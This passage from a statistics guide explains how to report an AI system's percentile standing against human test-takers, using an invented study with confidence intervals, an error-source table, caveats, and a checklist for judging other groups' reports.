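A two-sided interval is the best default because readers may care about either end. A lower bound suits a claim that the system is at least as good as some standard, or a result in which it beat everyone in the sample. An upper bound suits a claim that the system falls below a standard, such as being capable enough to need extra safeguards. For the invented system, the 95% lower bound is about 57% and the 95% upper bound is about 88%. The evaluator should choose the direction before seeing the results, because calculating both bounds and reporting the more striking one raises the chance of error from 5% to as much as 10%.

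Some readers only want to know how likely the system is to be above the median, which a Bayesian analysis answers directly and a confidence interval does not. With a prior that treats every size of lead as equally likely, the invented study gives a probability of about 98%. Adding the earlier allowances for contamination and poor elicitation lowers it to 97%, and the more pessimistic allowance for contamination lowers it to roughly 90%. The report should therefore state the prior next to the result.

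The system's percentile should appear there too, because readers could easily mistake "a 98% probability of being above the median" for "the 98th percentile". In a large enough study, a system at the 53rd percentile could have a 98% probability of being above the median.

Whole percentages are precise enough for most standings. When an interval is 38 points wide, the difference between 74.7% and 75% is too small to matter, and rerunning a 10,000-round bootstrap can move the interval's limits by a few tenths of a point. One decimal place is useful near the top of the scale, where 98.5% and 99.5% are very different claims.

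The evaluator should test any claim against the unrounded figures. If a system beats all 298 people in a sample, the lower bound is 98.9998%. That rounds to 99.0%, but it is slightly too low to support a claim that the system is above the 99th percentile.

### A model report

The report on the invented study could begin like this:

> On written reasoning tasks, the system is at the 75th percentile of adults with at least upper secondary education (95% confidence interval 52 to 90). Its average accuracy over five runs was higher than that of 150 of 200 adults, with no ties. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of people, tasks and runs, but not for changes to the prompt or grader. It is a t interval with 7 degrees of freedom for the system's lead over the average person, converted to percentiles assuming that human scores follow a bell curve.

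The table that goes with it gives the errors in the system's lead of 8 points over the average person.

| Source | Number | Treatment | Standard error of the lead | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, with 50 items each | 8 | Varied | 2.8 points | 82% |
| People | 200 | Varied | 1.2 points | 14% |
| Runs | 5 | Varied | 0.7 points | 5% |
| All three | | | 3.1 points | 100% |
| Prompt wordings | 1 | Held fixed | Not included (about 2 points in a pilot) | |
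| Graders | 1 | Held fixed | Not included (unknown) | |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The caveats follow:

> Another prompt could have given a different result, and including the pilot's estimate of this error would widen the interval to about 47 to 92. Contamination may have raised the system's accuracy by 0 to 4 points, and poor elicitation may have lowered it by 0 to 3 points. Adding the worst case in each direction to the interval of 52 to 90 gives a range of 39 to 94. All eight tasks require reading, so the result may not apply to reasoning about pictures or speech. The evaluator tested version 2.1 of the system without external tools from June 1 to June 5, 2026. The full table of scores is public, but the items are private.

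The first caveat matters because the lower limit of 52% is close to the median. The two-sided interval excludes the median only for the prompt the evaluator used, so the report should describe the system only as probably better than the median adult.

A misleading report of the same study would read, "The system is at the 75th percentile in reasoning (95% confidence interval 69 to 80)." The arithmetic is correct, but the interval includes only the error from the choice of people. It omits the error from the choice of tasks, which is the largest source, and from variation between runs. If evaluators repeated the study with new people, tasks and runs, intervals calculated this way would contain the system's true standing only about half the time. Readers would also conclude that the system is in the top third of adults, which the full interval does not support.

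The shorter interval would be acceptable with a narrower claim: "On these eight tasks, the system's average accuracy was higher than that of 75% of adults (69% to 80%, accounting only for uncertainty from sampling people)."

An evaluator who includes more sources of error gets a wider interval, so the study may appear less precise. Readers should check that two groups' intervals cover the same sources of error before comparing their widths.

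### Questions for judging another group's report

1. Which population does the percentile refer to, and how did the evaluator recruit people from it?
2. How many different tasks measured the faculty?
3. Does the interval allow for the choice of tasks, or only for people or repeated runs?
4. Are the error bars standard errors or confidence intervals, and at what level?
5. Did people and the system have the same items, instructions, tools and time?
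6. Did the evaluator choose the claim and the system's setup before seeing the results?
7. Does the claim still hold at the least favorable end of the interval, and how large a bias would overturn it?
8. Could someone outside the group recompute the interval from the published scores?
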